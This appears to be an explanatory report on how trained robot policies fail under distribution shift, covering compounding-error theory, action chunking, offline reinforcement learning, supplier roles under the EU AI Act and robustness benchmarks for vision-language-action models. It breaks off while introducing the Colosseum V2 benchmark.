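# How trained policies fail outside their training conditions, how this is detected, and what distributors owe users

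## What distribution shift is and who supplies trained policies

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a machine-learning system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. The problem is most serious for policies, which are trained systems that repeatedly choose actions based on what they observe. Examples include robot arm controllers, driving systems, and software agents that navigate web pages. A policy that performs well in conditions close to those of its training may fail as conditions become less similar, sometimes with no outward sign until something breaks.

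Policies also pass from one party to another. A laboratory trains one, a website offers it for download, another company builds it into a machine, and a fourth party runs the machine. Those who run the machine know the conditions of use but rarely how the policy was trained, and the laboratory has the reverse problem. The subject therefore includes technical questions about how policies fail and whether a program can detect it in time, as well as human and legal questions about whether warnings help those who receive them and what suppliers owe their users.

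In a hypothetical example, laboratory engineers steer a robot arm through several thousand runs in which it lifts an item out of a bin and puts it in a carton. They then train a policy to reproduce these movements. A warehouse operator buys the arm. In the warehouse, daylight comes through the roof, the cartons are glossy, some items weigh twice as much as anything it lifted in the laboratory, and the staff give instructions in their own words.

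### Basic terms

The state is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including facts that cameras don't show, such as an item's weight. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy through sensors. An action is a command to the motors. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) defines an episode as one recorded attempt at a task from start to end, and a trajectory as the sequence of observations and actions within it. The survey covers vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

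Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, put these pieces into a formal scheme. In simplified notation, one step of an episode runs as follows:

oₜ = g(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(a | oₜ, l),  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The sensors g turn the state s into an observation o. Given that observation and the instruction l, the policy π assigns a probability to each possible action, and the robot draws one action a. The physics of the world, f, then produces the next state.

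The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. Frequency matters because a robot can stay within that range and still reach a region with too few examples to support reliable behaviour (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). An out-of-distribution (OOD) state is therefore one that appears rarely or never in the training distribution.

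That is a working definition. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has not agreed on one, and they separate two ideas that the term tends to blur. One is a difference between the distribution of data in use, P_test, and the training distribution, P_train. The other is about which inputs a particular trained model can be trusted on. A model may do badly on a rare input even when P_test and P_train are identical, and a change that looks drastic to a person may not hurt its performance. In the simulation benchmark *RoboLab* (2026), for example, policies kept 90–100% success under new shadows, new colour temperatures and 500-fold changes in light intensity.

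### Why a policy differs from an image classifier

In the scheme above, the action aₜ helps determine the next state sₜ₊₁ and so the next observation, whereas a program that sorts photographs has no effect on which photograph it receives next. Suppose the arm closes its gripper a centimetre off centre, so that the item hangs at a tilt. The camera now shows a tilted item, which the training data rarely contain because the engineers gripped well, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. When a policy's own mistakes lead to more mistakes in this way, the growth in error is called compounding error.

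Standard machine-learning theory assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the training distribution, but the inputs a deployed policy receives are neither independent nor drawn from that distribution. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns from shuffled images of many trips in many kinds of weather, although a vehicle on any one trip probably meets only one kind. An error that averages out over a test set can therefore persist for a whole trip. They also describe a delivery drone that collects its data in slow, cautious flight. If the operator later relies on that data to let the drone fly aggressively, the change in flying style creates the shift.

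### Four kinds of change

Gao and colleagues sort changes by whether they alter the images at the start of a task, the wording of the instruction, or the actions an expert would take. Combinations of these three yield 22 narrower types. For most purposes, a coarser division into appearance, dynamics and task is enough, with one addition that their scheme leaves out.

Changes in appearance, such as different lighting or a moved camera, alter the pixels a policy receives but not the movement it should make. People can't reliably judge the effect of a change by how large it looks. Policies in *RoboLab* withstood extreme lighting, yet Kadam and Parsa cite tests in which moving the camera or altering the robot's starting pose cut success rates from about 95% to under 30%.

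A change in dynamics alters the physics f but may leave the image unchanged. For example, a box may look identical but hold a heavier item, or the road under a car may be wet. Gao and colleagues call such factors hidden because nothing in the image reveals them. Sinha and colleagues add gradual changes, such as when a drone's motors wear out and a learned model of its flight becomes dangerously inaccurate.

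A changed task or instruction may require new movements or only new understanding. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the instruction "put carrot on plate" becomes "put the orange object on the plate", and the arm should move exactly as before. If the instruction is instead to put the carrot in the sink, the arm must move differently. Gao and colleagues found that open-source VLA models often struggled with changes of meaning, even though their training had included internet-scale language data.

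The addition to Gao and colleagues' scheme is the set of states a policy reaches through its own errors. Their scheme defines visual change by the first observation of a task, so it leaves out a crooked grip halfway through an episode. *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), a study of flying robots that pick up and place objects, shows why the scheme should include such states. In its chained test, one policy picks up the object, a fixed expert controller carries it, and a second policy takes over within a metre of the target. A policy that does well when it starts from states produced by an expert can do worse from states produced by another policy, so testing each skill separately can overestimate the success of the whole job.

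Moving a policy to a new real-world setting mixes these kinds of shift. A new gripper, for example, both looks different and grips differently. In simulated pick-and-place trials with changed grippers and reference frames, the strongest VLA model in *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026) succeeded in 76 of 360 attempts, while a system that first measured the new robot cell succeeded in 230. But the system failed all 20 attempts with another gripper, whose fingertips close along an arc instead of in parallel, because of limits in its built-in model of grippers.

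Statisticians have older terms for some of these changes. In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs x changes but the right answer for each input, p(y | x), stays the same, as when a daytime vision model runs at night. In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. The heavier box is an example, since the same image now calls for a different action. The distinction matters in practice because, according to Sinha and colleagues, most methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs apply only to covariate shift.

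### The 2016 problem statement

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem a prominent place in the AI safety literature. It listed robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems on accidents, along with negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and safe exploration. It gave the example of an office-cleaning robot whose strategies might be dangerous on a factory floor, or which might try to wash an office pet with soap.

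"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a model that learns from a distribution p₀ and is then used on a different one, p*, with plenty of labelled data for the first and little or none for the second. The paper asks that the model often perform well on p* and that it recognise when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second requirement came from experience with speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and transcribed noisy speech wrongly but with high confidence.

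Amodei and colleagues reviewed one remedy that assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x) stays fixed. It gives each training example the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of the input's probability in use to its probability in training, so that situations more common in use count for more. The weights become unstable unless the two distributions are similar. Worse, without labels from the new setting nobody can test whether p(y | x) has stayed fixed, and if it has not, the system may fail silently. Amodei and colleagues described the usual arrangement as an "extremely brittle implicit contract" in which good performance follows only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rare in practice. Someone who downloads a policy relies on this condition without having seen the training distribution.

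The idea of distributional shift predates 2016. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which turned several safety problems into small test environments, credits it to a 2009 work by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues. The two learning algorithms it tested earned high visible reward but performed poorly on the robustness problems.

Another approach in the 2016 paper was to train on many distributions at once, and roboticists have pursued it vigorously. Kadam and Parsa trace the growth from about 130,000 robot episodes for the early model RT-1 to about 10,000 hours of robot data for π₀, a later model from Physical Intelligence. In tests of its successor, π₀.₅, data from other robots and environments was important for performance in unfamiliar homes. Agia nonetheless argues that everyday settings vary and change so much that any policy will eventually meet a situation it handles badly, however much data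 it was trained on. If so, larger datasets make such situations rarer but don't eliminate them, and the second demand in the 2016 paper still applies.

### From an unfamiliar state to a response

To meet that demand, a detector, which is a program that runs alongside the policy, must raise an alarm when the arm enters an unfamiliar state. The alarm must then trigger a warning or a fallback, such as stopping or handing control to a person, and a person or another system must respond.

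Often nobody can tell whether a state is unfamiliar, so problems can begin before any detector runs. Agia observes that a shift too small to notice may push a policy beyond the states its training data covers, and that the policy may then fail abruptly.

Agia defines a failure detector as a function that reads the trajectory so far and returns either "ok" or "failure" at each step. It can raise a false alarm, miss a failure, or raise a correct alarm too late, such as after the robot has dropped the item. A detector can only catch failures that affect what it measures. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) compares publicly released policies after hardware changes, which is roughly the situation of anyone who downloads one. In that comparison, the shift in the wrist camera's view ranked the visual risks but did not identify physical failures. Amodei and colleagues warned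 that safety checks that rely on machine learning may fail silently on the same unfamiliar data.

Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot must always do something, so it needs a fallback after an alarm. Their drone could respond to an alarm by landing on a busy road. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when an arm halts while holding a heavy crate over a walkway.

The last safeguard is often a person. Amodei and colleagues warned that in urgent situations there may be no time to ask for help, and that in complex tasks it may be unclear what to ask. A worker who has cleared twenty false alarms that morning may also press "resume" at the twenty-first alarm without checking it.

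Before a policy is first run, its supplier can state the operating domain, the conditions in which it says the policy may be used, in a manual or model card. A model card is a document released with a trained model that describes its training, intended use, test results and limits. With a warning such as "Not tested with items over two kilograms", the warehouse manager can identify items the policy wasn't tested on, provided that the manager receives the document and knows what the items weigh.

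### Who supplies a policy, and who knows what

| Party | Role in the warehouse example | Typically knows | Typically lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the arm's policy | Training data and test results | Conditions at each site |
| Hosting site | Offers the policy for download | What the uploader entered | Its own evidence on training or use |
| Seller | Sells the arm with the policy installed | Specifications and customers | Details of the training data |
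| Integrator | Mounts arm and cameras, may retrain the policy | Hardware and site layout | The original training data |
| Deployer | Runs the warehouse and puts the arm to use | Goods, lighting, pace of work | What the training covered |
| End user | Works beside the arm | What the arm is doing now | Most of the above |

Separate organisations can fill these roles. NVIDIA develops the robot model GR00T 1.7 and offers it through LeRobot, an open-source library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The library's standard dataset format, described in *LeRobot* (2026), can record the task, robot type, sensors and frame rate, which gives later parties some initial information about the data. Published papers often provide less. Of 43 works on robot manipulation that Kadam and Parsa examined, only 16 gave a single count of robot episodes, and some used phrases such as "thousands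 of hours".

One company can also hold several roles. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart of the imaginary arm. Siemens engineers adapted the pretrained π₀.₅ to pack transparent accessory bags into cartons at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. They worked out the procedure at a mock cell in a company laboratory, with around 900 episodes, and then collected 2,535 more on the factory floor, about ten hours of data. They also changed the site to suit the policy, adding light panels and fixtures that held the bin and carton in place.

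Final success rates still fell short of the team's expectations. In 65% of the failed episodes they analysed, some of a bag's contents stayed on top of the product. The team had manually steered the robot into failures to teach it to recover from mistakes, but they acknowledge that these may not match the failures the policy produces by itself. The integrator and deployer belonged to the same company and had full access to the site, whereas a buyer who receives only a finished arm has much less to work with.

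In the broad sense, a distributor is anyone who passes a trained policy to others, which can include developers, hosting sites, sellers and integrators. The EU's AI Act, which assigns different duties to different roles, defines the term more narrowly. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a distributor is someone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A firm that resells another company's branded robot arm would be a distributor under the Act, and the company behind the brand would be the provider.

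"Making available" covers free supply, but only in the course of a commercial activity, so on this wording a hobbyist who shares a policy outside any business is not an EU distributor. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so it covers the warehouse company but not a family with the same arm in its kitchen. RTR, the Austrian telecommunications and broadcasting regulator, notes that "users" and "affected persons" are not actors in the Act's sense, so the worker beside the arm has no role in the supply chain as the Act defines it.

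### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem can establish how fast errors may grow under stated assumptions, but not whether a particular robot arm in a particular warehouse meets them. Controlled experiments can identify the cause of a failure because the experimenter changes one thing, such as the camera's position, and keeps everything else the same. They provide little evidence about how often cameras get knocked out of position in practice, and many are run in simulation. Studies with human participants can measure who reacts to a warning and how quickly, but participants expect something to happen, which a worker at the end of a night shift may not.

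Investigations of crashes and recalls examine real events in detail. They seldom yield a failure rate, because uneventful hours leave few records, and one accident may have several causes. Surveys of model cards and manuals show what suppliers write down, but suppliers may know more than they write, and possibly no one reads all of it. Statutes set out what suppliers must disclose, but showing that suppliers comply requires separate evidence. A court decides who bears the loss in one case under one country's law, and disputes settled privately produce no ruling.

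## Theory of how small errors grow when a policy acts

A policy can drift into unfamiliar states even when its surroundings have not changed. If the engineers had trained the arm by behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy recorded expert actions, its errors could compound even if the warehouse were an exact copy of the laboratory. Depending on the kind of action, the physics and the data, the damage may grow exponentially with the length of the task or not grow with it at all.

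### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical result. It applies to an episode of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the arm makes no progress. The cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visits.

Until its first error the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it visits the same states and pays the same cost. The probability that the first error comes at step t is at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. In the worst case the policy never recovers and pays one extra unit at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 units. Adding up the steps gives

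extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂(T − 1) + … + ε_T

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, this bound is 12.75 out of a possible 50 units. If errors are independent, about 39% of episodes contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A policy that never recovers loses 10.9 units on average, slightly less than the bound, because a first error at step 30 requires 29 correct steps before it. A policy that recovered immediately from every error would lose only 0.5 units on average. Doubling the episode to 100 steps raises the bound to 50.5 units, about four times as much.

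The theorem is usually stated with a looser bound of εT² on the extra cost, or 25 units here. This bound allows for errors that cluster early. A policy with an average error rate of 1% over 50 steps could make all its errors at the first step, where it would fail half the time and lose the whole episode. No general bound can be much better, because in some problems the extra cost does grow in proportion to εT². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use must rely on its own previous prediction. The paper's formula for the expected number of mistakes gives about 9.4 in 50 steps when the training error is 1%.

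### Asking the expert about the policy's own states

Since the trouble comes from states the expert never visited, one remedy is to ask the expert what to do there. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed training a separate policy for each time step, each on the states that the earlier ones produce, which is impractical for long tasks. The method that Ross and colleagues introduced, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains one policy in rounds:

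1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken.
4. The engineers add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.

After many rounds the data cover the states that a learned policy is likely to reach, including the crooked grips.

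The proof compares the policy with hybrids in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert then takes over. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by expert control, adds at most u units to the remaining cost. If the policy disagrees with probability ε, the total extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. In the running example with u = 2, this bound is 1 unit.

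The improvement depends on u. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, as when the arm drops a glass bottle, u can be as large as T and the bound returns to εT². Here ε is the error rate on the policy's own states rather than the expert's, and the policy's states may be harder to learn. DAgger's guarantee therefore requires some available policy to copy the expert well across all the states collected. It also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't generally have, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly with uT.

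Running an imperfect policy on the machine and having an expert label the results is also a practical burden. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that access to the expert can be costly or infeasible, and that learning from fixed recordings remains the dominant practice.

### When the length of the task does little harm

Ross and Bagnell's theorem takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead analyzed how poorly a policy should be expected to perform after training on n demonstrations, and found that the quadratic growth can disappear without querying the expert further.

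Their result concerns logarithmic loss, a standard training objective also used for language models. The penalty for each recorded action is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave that action. Minimising the sum of these penalties selects the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable, so training controls errors over whole episodes.

Let q be the probability that the policy and a deterministic expert disagree anywhere in an episode. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, since they follow the same path until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the policy's states therefore adds no error. If R is the largest possible cost of an episode, the extra cost is at most Rq, and with probability 1 − δ

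extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the training could have chosen. The number of steps enters only through R. When every step can cost a unit, R equals T and the bound grows linearly. When an episode simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the length of the task drops out. For instance, with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the bound is 14% of the maximum cost, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500.

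These conditions require one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly and the policy to use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, quadratic growth returns. It can also be unavoidable when the expert acts at random and every step carries a penalty. Foster and colleagues proved that, under the favourable conditions, no method that queries the expert can do better than cloning in every case. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the cloned policy worse relative to the expert. They caution that querying may still help when no candidate matches the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for training on the learner's own states when the expert's feedback is noisy.

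### Why continuous actions are harder

All the results so far count an action as either right or wrong, which suits a policy that chooses a word or a chess move. But a motor command is a real number, and a policy that outputs 31.41 degrees where the expert chose 31.40 counts as wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple class of smooth functions that a program can learn from n examples to within an average distance of 1/n, while the share of outputs that are not exactly right stays at 100%. The error rate ε is then 1 and the earlier bounds are useless, so theorists have to measure how far an action is from the expert's.

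Small distances might do little harm in a system that recovers from disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore assume a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. They assume this both for the system left alone and for the system under the expert's control. They also assume that the expert is deterministic and smooth (its actions change gradually with the state).

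Even so, there are problems of this kind in which imitation fails badly. Let εₙ be the distance from the expert's actions that a good learning algorithm achieves on the expert's states after n demonstrations. For any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, at least one system in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least

C · min(1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²))

where C is a constant and L and M limit how steeply and how abruptly the policy may change. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 11 after 50 steps and about 17,000 after 200. A policy is simple in this sense if it is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. The theorem covers any method that learns only from the demonstrations, whatever objective it uses.

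### The argument from two systems

The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one of the parameter values that Simchowitz and colleagues allow, they are easy to write down. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v. The next state is

System 1: x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u,  y′ = −0.75x + v

System 2: x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u,  y′ = v

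With no action at all, both systems settle to zero. In system 1, x would grow by itself, but y pulls it back. Each system also has its own expert, which brings the state to zero in one step:

Expert 1: u = −1.5x − 0.75y,  v = 0.75x

Expert 2: u = 0.875x − 0.75y,  v = 0

In this part of the problem, every demonstration starts with x = 0. Both experts choose u = −0.75y and v = 0, and both systems go straight to zero. The demonstrations are identical for the two systems, so no algorithm can use them to tell which system it faces.

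A policy that copies the demonstrations must also choose u = −0.75y when x is zero. This cancels the influence of y on x, which had kept system 1 stable. Near zero, a smooth policy is approximately linear, so u ≈ ax − 0.75y for some number a. The demonstrations contain no information about a. Each step then multiplies x by about 1.5 + a in system 1 and −0.875 + a in system 2.

For x to shrink, the multiplier must be between −1 and 1, which requires a to be between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1 and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2. These ranges do not overlap, so every choice of a makes at least one system unstable. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of x by 1.1875 per step in both systems. Over 50 steps, it grows by a factor of about 5,400, as long as the state stays close enough to zero for the linear description to hold.

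To push x away from zero initially, the full construction adds a separate region where some episodes begin. There, the expert follows a complicated function that the policy can only approximate. The policy's small error, of about εₙ, makes x slightly non-zero one step later, whereas the expert's x is exactly zero.

Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but failing to copy the expert's response to y is itself a large error. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help, because the difference between two runs that receive identical noise still grows by the same factor. Knowing the physics would help, because an algorithm could then pick a value of a that suits the actual system.

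In simulations of the construction, as training went on, a cloned policy performed worse when run, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable and random actions don't react to x in a harmful way.

### Policies and data that escape the argument

This construction needs each of its restrictions on simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues show why with a one-dimensional system whose sign is unknown, such as one that follows either x′ = 1.5x + u or x′ = −1.5x + u. Any smooth, deterministic policy that depends only on x must fail in one of the two cases. But a policy that alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x reaches zero within two steps, because one of those actions cancels the drift exactly. A policy with memory can also use the first response to determine the sign and then apply the right correction.

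Randomness works if it depends on the state. A policy that chooses between −1.5x and 1.5x with equal probability has a 50% chance of reaching zero at each step, but x triples whenever it chooses wrong. A deterministic policy can get the same benefit by switching between the two corrections according to the size of x, but the switching bands become ever narrower near zero, which makes the policy far from smooth.

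These examples are stylised and may not carry over to every system. But Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that, for a broader class of smooth random policies, the error when the policy acts either compounds exponentially or shrinks more slowly with extra data than the error on the demonstrations does. They treat the better performance of diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, as preliminary evidence that complex policies help.

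Better data can also remove the problem. If the expert's states are spread out enough, plain cloning of a smooth expert has an extra cost of at most a constant times T times the sum of the training error and a small term. In the two-system example, such data would include states with x slightly off zero and show how the expert corrects them.

No choice of policy is enough to prevent rapid error growth when the system itself is unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm. For some such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error after T steps is at least proportional to 2ᵀεₙ, up to a fixed limit, for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations. This result holds even for policies with memory, randomness or abrupt changes, provided that the state has enough dimensions. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, an error εₙ of a thousandth can grow to the scale of the limit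 in about ten steps.

Many VLA models round each movement to one of a finite set of tokens instead of producing continuous outputs. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that this restores the milder results for discrete actions only under certain conditions. Rounding creates a mismatch with the expert that no amount of data removes. The effect of this mismatch grows only polynomially with T if the physics is stable and the probabilities of the policy's actions change gradually with the state, a condition that ordinary smoothness doesn't guarantee. Dividing each dimension into uniform bins is safer in this respect than using a learned set of tokens, which can fit the demonstrations closely and still change abruptly between nearby states.

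### Action chunking and deliberate disturbance

Most current robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out all or part of it before taking another. In the two-system example, feedback is harmful because the policy reacts to x in a way that makes x grow, though control engineers usually distrust acting without feedback.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking removes the exponential growth in error when the system is stable without feedback. The policy cannot react to a disturbance while a chunk runs, so the system's own dynamics have time to damp it. In system 1, with the planned actions held fixed, a displacement in x grows to about 2.1 times its original size after three steps but is below its original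 size by the tenth. Chunks must therefore be long enough for this damping to occur, but the required length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. With long enough chunks, the error over the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the chunk corresponds to a policy that would be stable under some imagined model of the physics. Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to ensure this. The robot must also carry out the chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first does not avoid the lower bound.

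Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy outputs target positions, which a fast low-level controller then tracks. In a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. It studies delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from k steps earlier. An older state has had less time to accumulate errors, so it is more likely to resemble the training data. For deterministic, smooth physics, the paper proves that error can grow as 2ᵀ for a policy that uses the current state, and that either chunking or delay reduces the bound to the order of (k + 1)^(T/k). With T = 50 and k = 10, the growth factor falls from about 10¹⁵ to about 160,000,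 which is still too large to provide a practical guarantee.

On one benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, delayed policies succeeded slightly more often than chunked ones, 94% against 89%. On a harder benchmark they succeeded less often. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays. They also found that human demonstrators pause at moments such as taking hold of a drawer handle, and that a policy that sees only the current image copies these pauses poorly. Stability is therefore only part of the reason chunking works in practice.

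For unstable systems, engineers have to change the data. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple method that adds random noise to the expert's commands before they reach the machine, but records the actions the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. The Siemens engineers' staged failures served the same purpose. The noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data contain the most examples in those directions.

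If the expert's control is stable and both the expert and the physics are smooth, the trajectory error under this scheme is at most proportional to T times the training error. The theorem uses an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed recordings, because disturbed ones alone drift away from the normal path. Engineers collect all the data once, without the repeated rounds that DAgger needs. In simulated locomotion tasks, the method performed about as well as DAgger.

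Noise does not appear to make chunking unnecessary in experiments so far. In an exploratory test, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that noise improved performance in some settings, but found no clear evidence that it let robots manage with shorter stretches of action without feedback. The test was confounded because noise also makes the expert's intentions harder to infer.

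### Overvalued actions in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning also trains on a fixed set of recordings, but these include rewards and may come from operators of mixed skill. The aim is to do better than the recordings. The program estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and repeatedly updates it towards

r + max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the next state. The maximum runs over all possible actions, including ones that nobody tried.

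The estimates for those actions are guesses, and taking the maximum favours guesses that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program would try that action, receive a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate. Offline, it cannot try the action to correct the estimate, and each update passes the inflated value back to earlier states. The resulting policy may prefer the actions least covered by the data.

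Pessimistic methods counter this by assuming the worst about what the data don't cover. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimated values of actions that the recordings rarely or never contain. Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids estimating the values of unseen actions during training. A policy trained pessimistically may pass over a good action that nobody recorded. Pessimism also can't supply missing information about the physics. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that their lower bounds also apply to offline reinforcement learning from the expert's demonstrations alone, even when the program is given the reward function.

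### From a bound to a particular robot

These theorems don't predict how often a given robot will fail. With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, the extra cost could be 0.5 units for an arm that always recovers at once, or nearly 11 for one that never does. To estimate the extra cost for the warehouse arm, its operator would need to know how it behaves after a mistake, which the error rate on expert states does not measure. The exponential lower bounds rule out a general guarantee, but they apply to systems that mathematicians built to be difficult, and a packing arm may be nothing like those systems. The favourable theorems require constants that the arm's developers rarely know.

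The theorems also assume that the physics and starting conditions are the same in use as in training. The effects of daylight, glossy cartons and heavier items add to any error the arm produces by itself. A developer who reports only a low prediction error on held-out demonstrations therefore tells the buyer little about either problem. Estimating a failure rate requires running the policy under the relevant conditions and counting the failures. Detecting the drift in time is a separate problem with its own limits.

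## Experiments that test policies under changed conditions

Researchers mostly count failures in simulation, where they can repeat a task hundreds of times. For VLA models, they usually start with LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Developers train a policy on demonstrations of the tasks, then run it 50 times on each. The best models succeed in over 95% of attempts.

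*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why that score is easy to reach. The test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by so little that a person can hardly see it, so a policy that had memorised its movements could pass. Two benchmarks from October 2025 kept the LIBERO tasks but changed the conditions.

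### One change at a time

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten publicly available models, varying one of seven factors at a time. They moved or turned the outside camera, changed the arm's starting pose, had a language model rewrite the instruction, changed the lighting, swapped the wall and table textures, added noise or blur to the image, and rearranged the objects. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the ten models. OpenVLA is an early open-source VLA model, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version with a different fine-tuning method.

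| Policy | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

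Across all ten models, changing the camera lowered performance by an average of 62 percentage points and changing the starting pose lowered it by 60, compared with 25 for wording and 23 for background. An unusual starting pose puts the arm in a state missing from the demonstrations even before it makes a mistake, and errors can compound from there.

The layout column combines two changes with very different effects. Five of the models lost little when Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the table, so they had learned to ignore clutter. They did much worse when the target object moved.

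Zhou and colleagues measured how far an object could be moved from its training position before the policies failed. OpenVLA and π₀ failed every attempt once the displacement passed 0.2 units on the benchmark's scale, and π₀.₅ did so at about 0.4. The arm typically reached for where the object had been in training. When the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the table, the policy still moved the arm to the bottle's usual spot and closed the empty gripper. With changed positions in the Goal suite, π₀.₅ succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two models in none, although all three do well on the standard test.

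Policies also failed to combine skills they had. One model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

### Why a policy can look robust to wording

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when its instructions were reworded, but this does not show that it understands language. A policy that ignores the instruction, so that π(a | o, l) is the same for every l, would lose no points. Only an instruction that should change the robot's behaviour can distinguish a policy that understands language from one that ignores it.

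Fei and colleagues first gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed in the Object suite and fell substantially only in the Long suite. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The policy had apparently learned to recognise the task from the picture. When Zhou and colleagues gave the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot similarly picked up the salad dressing as usual.

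A third benchmark, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), shows how this can distort a comparison between models. It trained two policies, π₀.₅ and ACT, on 28 simulated tasks for one or two arms, with 100 demonstrations per task. ACT is much smaller and has no pretraining. The benchmark then applied 19 kinds of change, with 200 attempts for each task and change.

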